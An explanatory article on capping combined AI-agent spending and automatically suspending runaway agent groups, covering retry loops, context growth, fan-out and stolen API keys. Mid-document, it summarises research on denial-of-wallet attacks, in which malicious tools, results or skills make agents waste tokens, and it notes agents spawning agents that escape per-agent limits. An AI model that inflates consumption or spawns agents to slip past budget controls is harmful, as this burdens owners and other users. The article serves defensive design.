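# Shared resource limits for groups of AI agents, and automatic suspension of runaway consumption

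## What group limits and automatic suspension are meant to do

A group limit is a cap on what several AI agents may together consume over a stated period, such as a day. It may apply to money, computing capacity, or tokens, the units in which AI companies meter text. Automatic suspension means that software stops the whole group from consuming more once it reaches the cap, without waiting for a person to act. A person can later reverse the suspension. Organisations need both because agents consume resources as they work, often unattended. A dozen agents can each stay within their own limits and still exhaust a shared budget together, or crowd out everyone else who uses the same service.

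### How agents work, and how the bill grows

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent runs in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a file reader. The model's output names a tool to use, and the program runs that tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or something outside the loop stops it. Each round is called a turn or step.

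A coordinator is an agent with a tool for starting other agents. It splits a large task into pieces and writes an instruction for each one. Each worker agent takes one piece, runs its own loop and returns its result, and the coordinator combines the results. Engineers use the term "fan-out" for splitting one task into many parallel calls or further agents. Fan-out saves a lot of time, but it also means that one person's request can set off hundreds of model calls that the person never sees.

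Model providers, the companies that run the models and sell access to them, charge for those calls by the token. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. At invented prices of $3 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.10. The program can count the input tokens before it sends the call and set a maximum on the output, so it can calculate the most the call might cost. It can get the actual cost only when the call ends. Until then, the call is "in flight", and no record shows its cost.

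Each turn also costs more as a run goes on. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program typically resends the conversation so far with every turn, and the input keeps growing. OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, puts the cost of a turn at roughly $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50, or 500 times as much, by turn 100, according to the trade outlet SC Media.

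Ordinary use can cause runaway consumption without a bug or an attacker. *Who Cares About LLM costs?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes how a feature works well, usage climbs, and an agent loop makes three or four model calls per user action instead of one, until somebody sees the cost on the billing page. A coordinator with twenty workers multiplies the calls by much more than that.

### An invented example: 21 agents and $60 a day

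In an invented example, one coordinator agent and 20 worker agents review documents for a firm. Each of the 21 agents has a per-agent limit of $5 a day, which is a cap on what that agent may consume, checked without regard to the others. The owner can afford $60 a day for the group. A model call usually costs $0.10 and never more than $0.40, and a busy agent makes two calls a minute.

On a normal day an agent costs $2 on average, with a standard deviation of $1. If the daily costs follow a bell curve, about two days in three fall between $1 and $3. The $2 pays for about twenty calls, or ten minutes of busy work. A normal day for all 21 agents costs $42, which leaves $18 of the owner's $60 budget. But the agents' individual limits of $5 add up to $105, more than the owner's budget.

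### Four controls that people confuse

Dashboards and product pages use "limit", "cap", "quota" and "budget" more or less interchangeably, for controls that do quite different jobs.

| Control | What it bounds | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Consumption per minute | The total, if the agents keep going |
| Step limit | Turns in one run of one agent | The cost of each turn, and the number of runs and agents |
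| Spending alert | Nothing | Everything, until somebody acts on it |
| Hard cumulative limit | The total over a period, for whatever the meter counts | Speed within the period, and anything the meter misses |

A rate limit of two calls a minute for each agent in the invented group would never slow a busy agent. Yet 21 agents calling at that rate around the clock would make 60,480 calls in a day and spend $6,048, about a hundred times the budget. A rate limit strict enough to hold the group to $60 a day, at the usual cost of a call, would make each agent wait some 50 minutes between calls, and the document review would stall. Rate limits are useful for protecting capacity from sudden surges, but they are a bad way to enforce a daily budget on work that comes in bursts.

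A step limit is meant to stop an agent stuck in a loop by ending the run after a set number of turns, here fifty. In the invented example, fifty turns cost $5 at the usual price per call and $20 at the highest, so the limit fixes the cost of a single run only to within a factor of four. The count also restarts with every run. If the coordinator responds to a failed worker by starting another, each replacement gets another fifty turns, and no counter shows a problem. Timeouts, which limit how long a run can last, have the same weakness. Concurrency limits cap how many agents run at once, but not how long they run. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the documentation for its agent workflows, lists timeouts and concurrency limits alongside rate limits and manual review as separate layers of defence against runaway workflows.

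A spending alert tells people about spending but doesn't stop it. If the owner of the invented group sets an alert at $50 and it arrives while all 21 agents are busy, the group is spending $4.20 a minute (42 calls at $0.10 each), so the remaining $10 lasts less than two and a half minutes. In that time, the owner would have to see the message, believe it and find the right switch to turn off, possibly at three in the morning. Alerts are still worth having because they give people a chance to look at unusual spending before anything stops, but if they are the only control, the money is likely to be gone before anyone acts.

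The last of the four is the hard cumulative limit. The enforcing software keeps a running total of consumption since the start of the period and refuses further calls once the total reaches the limit. It is the only one of the four that uses the same quantity as the owner's budget, dollars per day. It does not control the rate of spending, so the invented group at full pace could spend its $60 in about 14 minutes and then sit idle until midnight. Calls in progress when the refusals begin must still be paid for, so the group ends somewhat above the limit, and this excess is called the overshoot. The limit also doesn't account for the value of the work. It will stop a productive group on a heavy day as readily as a broken one, and stopping the productive group is a false suspension.

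Most importantly, the term "hard cumulative limit" does not specify whose consumption counts toward the total. The $5 limits in the invented example are hard and cumulative, but the group can still spend $105.

Rate limits and cumulative limits are easy to confuse, partly because both cap an amount per period, such as 40 calls a minute or 600 calls a day. In practice, they differ in whether that period matches the budget's. Guidance tends to blur this difference. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* puts rate limiting and user quotas in one recommendation, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* lists quotas under rate limiting. A reader who follows either one could set a per-minute limit, assume it also serves as a quota, and have no limit that keeps a day's spending close to the budget.

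Other guidance treats spending limits and automatic suspension as separate controls. SC Media reports that Forcepoint, a security company, recommends hard spending caps for each API key (the secret code a provider uses to identify which account to bill) and, separately, circuit breakers, which stop an agent that exceeds a limit on steps, recursion depth or cost per run. Eilon Cohen, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, wants budgets for each user and each session, as well as step limits, timeouts, concurrency controls and circuit breakers. These limits can apply to a key, a user, a session or a run, none of which is necessarily the group that shares the money.

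A hard limit blocks the next call but does not itself stop the agents. Without suspension, they may keep running, retrying the blocked call and using resources the limit does not cover. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, a specification for software that contains agents, has separate parts for resource constraints, rate limiting, a kill switch and quarantine.

### The task as the standards state it

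The closest thing to an official statement of the task is a control in the Secure Controls Framework, a free catalogue of 1,534 controls. Controls are measures that organisations adopt to manage security and privacy risks, and auditors can check organisations against them. Control AAT-28.3, *Resource Exhaustion & DoS Resilience*, reads: "Mechanisms exist to monitor and prevent resource overload or Denial of Service (DoS) conditions". (Denial of service means that legitimate users cannot get the service they need.) It lists three means: "Enforcement of quotas", "Workload controls" and "Auto-suspension of runaway AI agent processes". This wording is from release 2026.2, as reproduced on the catalogue site STIG Viewer. The framework's release notes show that the control was added in version 2025.3.

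The sentence is enough to put the subject on an auditor's checklist, but it is too vague to build from. It gives no amount, no period, and no test for when a process counts as runaway. A workable test is that consumption keeps growing without matching progress on the task, whether by accident or through an attack. The sentence also doesn't specify whether a quota belongs to one agent or to many. The owner in the invented example could therefore set a $5 quota on each agent, suspend each agent that reaches it, and plausibly claim to have met the control on a day when the group spent $105.

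A neighbouring control, the Secure Controls Framework's *Resource Limiting* (AAT-29.24), addresses budgets more directly. It covers automated limits on energy, processing capacity and "financial consumption", with an allocated budget as its example. People usually allocate budgets to projects and departments, seldom to a single agent, so the control is most naturally read as describing a group limit, although this is an interpretation.

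OWASP treats runaway consumption as a risk, which it calls unbounded consumption. In the 2025 edition of its list for applications that use language models, OWASP wrote that the weakness occurs when an application "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model to produce output. The consequences it named were denial of service, economic loss, degraded service and theft of the model by copying its behaviour. Unbounded consumption ranked tenth of ten in that edition and sixth in the next, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3.

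Unbounded consumption's rise of four places is decent evidence that people who run these systems worry about it more than they did a year ago, but much weaker evidence that runaway bills have become more common. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that a vote of practitioners carried 75% of the weight in the ranking and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%. It attributes the rise to practitioners taking resource and cost exhaustion more seriously.

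The change in content matters more for setting limits. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the new text, the entry has moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which attackers can set off "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". On this view, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because one crafted request can cost as much as a great many ordinary ones. The entry therefore calls for spending caps, agent-level circuit breakers and controls that count tokens.

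The guidance falls short because it sets limits "at the level of the agent" rather than for the group. The 2025 recommendations similarly aimed to stop "any single user or request from consuming excessive resources", and the closest they came to a combined total was a restriction on queued and total actions. The 2026 list also treats the model as a component inside an application. Help Net Security quotes the list's project leads as saying that once the model "becomes an actor", with tools and memory, the risk belongs to a separate OWASP list for agentic applications. A coordinator with 20 workers clearly counts as an actor in this sense. In September, OWASP (2026) also announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which it said would extend its guidance towards enforcement while agents run.

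### The order of the work

The owner has five jobs, each of which depends on the one before. The first is to define the group by deciding whose consumption counts toward the total. This looks easy in the invented example, where 21 agents share one budget, but if the coordinator starts a twenty-second agent, the owner has to decide whether it counts too. The second job is to keep one running total of every member's calls, including those still in progress.

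The owner can choose the limits only after that. The example group needs a hard limit that keeps the bill within $60 even after overshoot, and a lower warning limit that alerts someone or slows the agents down. Both must be far enough above the normal $42 that a heavy day of legitimate work does not trigger them. Suspension must stop the whole group at once, including the coordinator, which would otherwise keep replacing the stopped workers. Finally, the owner tests the suspension by deliberately making the group run away, using harmless work and a small limit, and measures how much it consumes before it stops.

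## How costs run away and service is denied

A single agent stuck in a loop can run up charges while its owner is away. Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news outlet Semafor, describes such a case in *AI makes mistakes, too*. He had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project. The agent went into a loop on a remote computer, reviewing the same data repeatedly while he spent two weeks in Europe with patchy data coverage and didn't check on it. When he got back, he found that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. The bill came to just under $500, and OpenAI gave no refund.

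Prepaid credit ordinarily works as a hard limit, because the provider refuses calls once the credit is gone. Automatic top-ups removed that limit. Albergotti had never capped them, so a $5 charge went through close to a hundred times. It is less clear why the agent looped. The only explanation, that the agent took its prompt "too literally", was generated by Codex itself, and a model's account of its own failure is weak evidence.

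### Khan's catalog of overruns

One bill can't show whether the problem is widespread. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) looked for more cases among agent frameworks, the code libraries that developers use to build agents. Khan searched GitHub, where developers share code and users report faults as "issues", and selected popular projects that offered a budget or token setting or had an issue about runaway spending. Searching their issues for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" gave 167 candidates. Khan kept 110 that stated a loss, described a specific fault or had been acknowledged by the project's maintainers.

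Of the 110 entries, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun that had already happened. These incidents come from 21 frameworks and span 2023 to 2026. The other 47 entries are supporting evidence: 28 cases where maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and five borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight groups by mechanism.

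| What went wrong | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control in the framework | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out through delegation | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

In a retry loop, a tool call fails, the program passes the error message to the model, and the model's next output repeats the call. Ordinary software usually counts its retries and stops after a few. An agent may have no such counter, because each new attempt looks like one more step of the task. Each attempt also needs another model call and adds an error message to the conversation, so the next one costs slightly more. In the invented group, a worker stuck like this at two calls a minute would spend about $12 an hour.

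The context is everything the program sends the model in one call, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results. It can grow in places people don't think to check. In one framework that Khan examined, the component that tracked an agent's activity sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Shortening the context is also risky. The maintainer of another framework said the project had decided not to shorten the record of an agent's steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors", meaning the agent would continue without information it needed and nobody would know.

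Delegation multiplies the effect of any other fault. If each of the 20 workers in the invented group could start 20 agents of its own, one request would lead to 421 agents, counting the coordinator. A coordinator that keeps replacing failed workers adds more agents.

A missing budget control lets a runaway continue, though it doesn't start one. Some frameworks had no way to cap total spending. Khan also found developers using caps on turns as if they were caps on cost. Poor visibility also prolongs runaways, because people take longer to intervene when the screen shows no cost or the wrong one.

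Most of the losses that users stated in the catalog were minor. The largest, about $2,150 for a single user, dominates the catalog's monetary total. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days when the step that condenses a long conversation kept repeating. Maintainers often fixed such bugs within a day or two of the report. Khan found no case in which anything stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it, but the search was unlikely to find one because people rarely file a complaint about an overrun that never happened.

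To check the counts, a second rater labelled the entries independently, and Khan measured the raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was a high 0.837 for the type of case (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement or feature request) but only 0.44 for the mechanism. The raters agreed reasonably well on poor visibility and on costly media, but the other groups overlapped. A runaway worker that retries, fills its context with errors and triggers a replacement could plausibly go in any of three rows. Khan therefore calls the eight groups exploratory, and the table isn't enough to conclude that retry loops are the leading cause of overruns.

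The count of 63 incidents is also less certain than it looks. The raters scored the labels in the brackets above, but Khan made the split between 63 incidents and 47 supporting entries, and warns that the count depends on where one draws the line between a bug report and a feature request.

The catalog shows that overruns recur, but not how often. Khan chose projects partly because they had this problem, and nobody knows how many agent runs the 110 entries came from. The catalog omits closed products and incidents that companies kept private. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the number of frameworks and users was also growing, and Khan draws no conclusion from the rise.

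To check the selection problem, Khan also took 20 projects ranked by popularity alone and found apparent overruns or related gaps in 12 of them. This is helpful, although only one person coded those cases and many of the judgements rested on an issue's title and first comment. Altogether, the catalog is good evidence that anyone running agents should have a spending limit, and no evidence at all about the odds of needing it this year. (Khan also built and tested a budgeting library, which is a separate matter from the catalog.)

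### Why a long run costs more than two short ones

Growing context raises the cost of every other fault. If a run begins with a prompt of P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the program resends the whole context with each call, then the first call has P input tokens, the second has P + T, and call n has P + (n − 1)T.

Over N calls, the program sends the initial prompt N times. It sends the first tool result N − 1 times, the next one N − 2 times, and so on down to the last result, which it never resends because the run is over. The numbers from 1 to N − 1 add up to N(N − 1)/2, which gives the formula in Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*:

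Total input tokens = N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows with the square of that number, so doubling the number of calls in a long run roughly quadruples the second part.

A worker in the invented group has an initial prompt of 4,800 tokens and receives tool results of 1,600 tokens each. Over 20 calls, the initial prompt accounts for 96,000 input tokens and the tool results for 304,000. These 400,000 tokens cost $1.20 at the invented price of $3 per million. The 20 calls also produce 2,000 output tokens each, which add a total of $0.80 at $20 per million. The worker's normal cost for a day is therefore $2.

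If the worker makes 40 calls in the same run, the input rises to 1,440,000 tokens, or 3.6 times as many, and the whole run costs $5.92. Two separate runs of 20 calls would have cost $4. At a flat $0.10 per call, the worker could make 50 calls within its $5 limit, but because its history keeps growing, the 37th call takes it over. Multiplying the usual cost of a call by the number of calls therefore underestimates the cost of a runaway, and the error grows the longer the runaway lasts.

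The formula assumes that every tool result has the same length and that the program drops nothing. It also leaves out the model's own output, which many programs keep. Providers often cache recently processed input and charge less for it, which lowers the price of repeated tokens, but their number still grows.

Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of keeping history by running the same 12 tasks with and without earlier tool results in the context. Even with cached input at its lower price, keeping the full results cost 22% more than dropping them with one provider and 36% more with another. These differences are modest compared with what the formula predicts for long runs. Programs keep the history because some tasks depend on it. In another version of the 12 tasks, where each step returned information the agent needed to finish, agents succeeded only twice with each provider without the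 history, compared with at least ten times with it.

### Attacks that inflate the bill

A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for unwanted metered work. An attacker can do this by controlling something the agent reads, such as a tool's results or a document, without needing a password or access to the victim's computer.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe three classes of attack. The first puts useless content into the conversation, where the victim pays for it again with every later call. The second uses oversized tool results, which are costly in themselves and can also lead the model to write at length. The third feeds the agent repeated errors so that it keeps retrying. All three deliberately exploit weaknesses that also cause accidental overruns. The agent may still finish its task correctly, so an owner who checks only the quality of the work might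 not notice the attack until the bill arrives.

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks through a malicious tool that the agent already had permission to use. They did 243 runs, including some harmless ones for comparison, on models from six families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme run, all its calls together used 14,293 times as many input tokens as the first call.

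That number is a ratio to the first call, which was probably very short because the sessions started from a trigger of only two to ten tokens. A short first call makes the ratio large. In the worked example, the 40-call run uses 300 times the input of its first call. If the initial prompt had 100 tokens instead of 4,800, the run would use about 13% fewer tokens in total, but the ratio would rise to 12,520. A high ratio shows that a small request can set off a lot of work, which matters for security, but it is a poor measure of the total bill.

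The dollar figures from the same project are more useful to someone setting a budget. Zhang and colleagues could calculate the cost of 69 attack sessions and nine harmless ones, out of 256 runs in a slightly larger set than the one above. Of the 69 attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, while the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. The average attack session cost $0.82 and the worst $3.40. Nine harmless sessions is a very small sample, and a long legitimate task could easily cost more than any of them. The researchers also capped turns and spending, so an attack without those caps could cost more than $3.40.

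The results also varied a lot from run to run. On Llama 3.3, every run of the bluntest attack ended within two turns, while attacks that began quietly lasted longer and consumed far more. The owner can't rely on a runaway stopping by itself, although some do.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measured output instead of input. Many earlier attacks tried to make a model write as much as possible in one call, so the provider's limit on output per call contained the damage. Zhou and colleagues spread the work over several calls. Each call stayed within the limit of 16,384 output tokens, but the average attacked query used between 57,000 and 90,000 across all its calls.

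Their headline figure is an increase of up to 658 times, which they and Chen and colleagues both describe as an increase in cost. The figure measures output tokens per query, but a bill also includes input. It depends heavily on the starting point too. In the 658-fold case, a model went from 87 output tokens to 57,255. In the case with the smallest increase, about 66-fold, another model went from 1,298 to 85,037, so it ended up using more output tokens than the first. All the tests ran in a simulator with simple one-tool tasks, and Zhou and colleagues say that results may differ in real deployments.

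A real deployment is what Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested. They used OpenClaw, a personal agent that people extend by installing "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that often come from strangers. With a malicious skill installed, three commercial models used between 2.74 and 16.4 times the input tokens of a normal request. (Some papers cite an increase of six to seven times, which comes from an earlier version of the work.)

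These ratios are so much lower for two reasons. A normal OpenClaw request already uses 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, because the program sends the instructions for every installed skill with every call. The models also wrote small scripts to produce the text that the malicious skill called for, instead of generating it token by token. Output stayed below 6,000 tokens, and most of the extra cost came from resending the context.

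The two studies differ much less in dollar costs than in ratios. The most expensive configuration in Dong and Lu's tests cost $1.01 per request, up from $0.19, and the agent didn't return the right answer. Zhang and colleagues' most expensive session cost $3.40. The largest costs therefore differ by a factor of just over three, compared with nearly 900 for the largest ratios. This comparison is rough because the models and prices were different, and Dong and Lu's costs are upper bounds that leave out the caching discount. It is still a good reason to ask for the dollar amount when someone quotes a multiple.

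In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for ways to exhaust the memory or disk space of the machine that runs the agent, and did not measure tokens. Their testing tool, AgentDoS, found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents. One agent limited the time for each download and the number of messages in each session, but it kept the downloaded files after the session ended, so the disk could slowly fill up even if every session stayed within its limits.

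| Study | Setting | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Test sessions on six model families | Input of all calls, relative to the first call | Up to 14,293 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated agent, six models | Output per query, relative to an honest tool | 66 to 658 times |
| Dong and Lu | Full OpenClaw installation, three models | Input per request, relative to a normal request | 2.74 to 16.4 times |
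| Luo and colleagues | 20 open-source agents | Ways to exhaust memory or disk | 36 vulnerabilities in 16 agents |

The researchers in these projects attacked their own systems and showed that such attacks work, but not how often criminals use them.

### Stolen keys

Thieves who want free computing can more simply steal an API key and send their own requests on the victim's account. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs*, which credits The Register, reports that a startup of three developers in Mexico got a bill for $82,314 after someone used its key for Google's Gemini models on February 11 and 12, 2026. The startup normally spent about $180 a month, so two days of theft cost as much as 38 years of ordinary use. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the startup said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Tom's Hardware's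 *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* traces the story to the developer's own Reddit post, so the amount is a victim's claim that several outlets repeated, not one they established independently.

*Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, gives a similar account. The poster, who runs the website of a family tyre shop in Brazil, reports $7,500 in charges within one hour on June 10, 2026, with another $6,500 pending. The shop's usual bill was about $44 a month. The key dated from 2021 and was meant only for Google Maps, whose keys website owners routinely put in public code. The poster says that when the shop later enabled Gemini for an internal app, the old public key gained access to it without warning.

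Both cases matter to someone limiting a group of agents, even though neither involved agents belonging to the victim. A thief with the provider's key calls the provider directly, so a limit inside the agents' own software can't stop those calls. Only a limit that the provider enforces on the key or the account covers both the agents and the thief. At $7,500 an hour, the invented group's $60 would last less than 30 seconds, which is too short for any spending alert to help.

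### Crowding out other users

Agents share rate limits as well as money. Providers limit how many requests or tokens a customer's account may use per minute, and agents, staff and customer-facing products often draw on the same account. If one group of agents uses up that allowance, the provider refuses calls from everyone else, including those with plenty of money left in their budgets. Dong and Lu warn that a drained quota could disrupt other work in this way, although they did not measure it.

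Organisations that run models on their own hardware face a shortage of memory instead. While a model works through a conversation, the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it store intermediate results for every token, so a long conversation takes up space that other requests need. The clearest measurement of agents harming other users comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested a server with eight GPUs and up to 25 queries at a time. At their peak, conversations in normal use typically filled less than 1% of the memory set aside for them, compared with 35% to 74% under attack. Although the memory never filled up, a harmless workload running alongside the attack slowed to about half its usual speed on average, and lost 66% of its speed in the worst case.

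For some services, slowness alone counts as an outage. A shopping agent that takes several minutes to put one item in a basket is of little use to the customer, even if it chooses well. *OTora*, a project that tests agents by attacking them, made models produce up to ten times as much reasoning text and slowed the agents by a similar order of magnitude, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Tools can also fail under the load, and retries make this much worse. Suppose that a document store goes down. The network library tries each request four times before it reports a failure. The code around the tool counts those four tries as one failed attempt and makes four attempts in all. The agent calls the tool four times before it gives up. The document store therefore receives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls for one piece of work. If all 20 workers in the invented group need the store at that moment, it receives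 1,280 calls instead of 20 while someone is trying to restart it.

No layer has made more than four attempts at its own job, so every layer appears to respect a limit of four retries. The multiplication is also hard to notice in everyday use. If calls fail at random half of the time, each piece of work takes two calls on average, and if nine out of ten fail, it takes about ten. The full 64 calls happen only when every call fails, so a system can seem fine through months of small faults and then flood a service during the first real outage.

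The cost of those calls depends on the fault. If the provider refuses a call outright, it usually charges nothing for tokens. But if the model finishes its answer and the program rejects it for being in the wrong format, the owner pays full price each time. At $0.10 a call, 64 such attempts cost $6.40 for a step that should have cost $0.10. An agent's $5 limit would stop the retries sooner, but only after the agent had spent its entire allowance on one step.

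### When the budget itself runs out

When agents share a budget, reaching its hard limit causes an outage for all of them. Their work stops until the next budget period begins or somebody raises the limit, even if the model, tools and network are working.

According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack can use up a finite budget before the legitimate work is done, and without a finite budget, the cost can keep rising. Zhou and colleagues tested token caps and tool-call limits for each session. These limits reduced the worst-case cost, but the attack continued and tended to use as much of the allowance as it could. Most of the models still usually finished the task, so these tests show wasted money rather than interrupted work. An attacker who wants to stop the work, whatever the cost to the victim, may prefer a victim with a small budget.

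Hard limits are still worth having, because an owner can end an outage by restoring the budget, while an $82,314 bill is much harder to undo. But an attacker or a bug can stop the group by using up the amount between its normal use and its limit, which is $18 a day in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cost of $0.82 per attack session, so 22 sessions would use up that amount. If those sessions were spread evenly over the 21 agents, they would add less than $1 to each agent's usual $2, and every agent would still be well below its $5 limit.

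## Why limits on each agent miss the group's total

The invented group can exceed its budget without any attack. Its 21 agents can each spend up to $5 a day, or $105 in total, against a budget of $60. If every agent spends $4.50, none reaches its limit, so no software refuses a call, and the group spends $94.50. The group exceeds its budget whenever its agents spend more than about $2.86 each on average ($60 divided by 21). This happens, for example, if seven agents reach $5 while the other fourteen spend their normal $2.

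OWASP's 2026 list describes the same problem for requests and sessions. In a passage that SC Media quotes, each request stays within its budget, "yet the aggregate across many concurrent or long-lived sessions reaches hundreds of dollars". If the cost of a turn rises linearly to OWASP's figure of $0.50 by turn 100, a 100-turn session costs about $25, and ten such sessions cost about $250.

### Limits that add up to more than the budget

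Owners have good reason to set limits that add up to too much, because each agent needs room for a heavy day. A $5 limit lets an agent in the hypothetical group spend two and a half times its normal amount. The owner is assuming that the heavy days won't coincide.

Some companies also rely on individual limits to control their total spending on AI. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April. It has since limited each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, as Lung reported in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (2026). Each tool has a separate limit, so an employee with three tools may spend $4,500 a month. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees using two tools each, the same limits would add up to $3 million a month. That total rises with each new user or tool, even if the individual limits stay the same.

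*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reports that the number of people using AI tools at Uber has more than quadrupled and that weekly agent requests have grown 9.4-fold since February. Total spending has been stable since April. Uber's explanation is that each request now costs less, partly because the company sends small tasks to cheaper models, keeps interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens and shows engineers the running cost. The $1,500 limit may also have helped, but it allows four times as many users to spend four times as much, so it can't explain the stable total by itself.

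A cap can also be too far above normal use to affect the bill. Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that Apple cut the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200. His sources are unnamed, and Apple declined to comment. Some employees said few people had been using the full $300, and the savings remain unclear. If 100 engineers each usually spend $60 a day (again invented numbers), the cut would lower the permitted daily total from $30,000 to $20,000 but leave the actual bill at $6,000. The bill could still more than triple without any engineer exceeding the new cap.

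### Fresh allowances for new agents

Agents sometimes build their own agents, and the business newspaper Mint lists this among the reasons for rising AI bills. If every new agent automatically gets a $5 limit, each agent that starts another raises the amount the group may spend by $5.

Suppose one agent starts four others, each of those starts four more, and this continues for four generations. There are then 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 agents.

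| Generations after the first agent | New agents | Agents in total | Cost at $2 each | Permitted at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $2 | $5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | $10 | $25 |
| 2 | 16 | 21 | $42 | $105 |
| 3 | 64 | 85 | $170 | $425 |
| 4 | 256 | 341 | $682 | $1,705 |

After two generations there are 21 agents, as many as in the invented group, and they cost the normal $42. Two generations later the cost is $682, more than eleven times the budget, although each agent has spent only the usual $2 for the day. Halving each agent's limit to $2.50 would not stop any of them. A limit on generations that prevented the last one would help more, because it would remove three-quarters of the agents, but the remaining 85 would still cost $170.

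One solution is to count an agent's resource use toward its ancestors' totals as well. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, counts model calls, tool calls, processor time and several other resources against the agent that uses them, the agent that started it, and so on up the chain. If an owner applied the same rule to money and gave the first agent a limit of $60, that agent and all its descendants would share the $60, however many there were.

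Khan's budgeting library works in the opposite direction. An agent that delegates work splits its remaining budget into parts that add up to the original amount, and it can't spend the original afterwards. With either method, starting another agent doesn't increase what the whole family may spend. Neither method helps if a person or a scheduled job starts a second, unrelated family with its own new budget.

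### Counters that restart from zero

A restart can also give an existing agent a new allowance. If the agent's program keeps its running count in memory, the count is lost when the program stops. Suppose a worker has a $5 limit, and ten times in a day it spends $4.50, crashes, and restarts with a count of zero. It can spend $45 that day without reaching its limit.

Runaway consumption can itself cause the crashes. A worker's conversation may grow too long for a single model call, which makes the program fail. If a supervising program then restarts the worker on the same document, the conversation will probably grow too long again. Routine maintenance can also restart the whole group. If two software updates in one day each restarted all 21 agents, every agent would get three $5 allowances, and the permitted total would rise to $315.

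The owner can avoid this by storing the count outside the agent's program, under a name that stays the same after a restart. Some systems give a restarted agent a new identifier, so a count stored under the old identifier survives but the software no longer applies it to the agent.

### Several keys, tools and providers

Even a permanent counter records only the consumption that passes through it. If each agent in the hypothetical group uses two model providers and has a $5 daily limit with each, it can spend $10 a day and the group can spend $210. Paid search services and other metered tools add to this. Mint quotes an executive at a large American technology company who expects "an absolute nightmare", because big companies use hundreds of programs and most will probably offer their own agents.

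Some provider limits cover many agents together. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits that apply to a customer's whole organisation and others that the customer can set for individual workspaces, which are subdivisions of the account. But an organisation-wide limit covers only what the customer buys from that provider. Even charges for Anthropic's own models can be split across two bills, because customers who use the Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, pay through AWS Marketplace instead of buying credit from Anthropic, as a later version of *Rate limits* explains.

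Khan compares several places to put a budget and finds similar gaps. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to models, can cut off a session that exceeds its budget, but it can't enforce one budget across several providers or a separate one for each agent in a session. A budget inside one running program doesn't cover other programs. The owner therefore has to check which calls a limit counts before relying on it.

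### Small rises across the whole group

Anomaly detection on each agent can miss the same overspending that the limits miss. The software learns what an agent normally spends and raises an alarm on unusual days, for example when spending is more than three standard deviations above the agent's average. In the invented group, that threshold is $5, the same as the limit.

Suppose a new version of the model writes longer answers, and each agent's daily spending rises from $2 to $2.80, which is 0.8 standard deviations above normal. An agent spends at least that much on about one normal day in five, so an alarm set at $2.80 would go off for four or five of the 21 agents on a normal day. Yet the group's daily spending has risen from $42 to $58.80, which adds about $500 a month.

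If the agents' spending varies independently, the rise is much easier to see in the total, because the 21 rises add up in full while the agents' random ups and downs partly cancel out. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent amounts add up. Each agent has a variance of 1, so the total has a variance of 21 and a standard deviation of √21, or $4.58. The group's rise of $16.80 is therefore 16.80 / 4.58 = 3.67 standard deviations above normal. By chance alone, a total that high would occur on about one day in 22 years.

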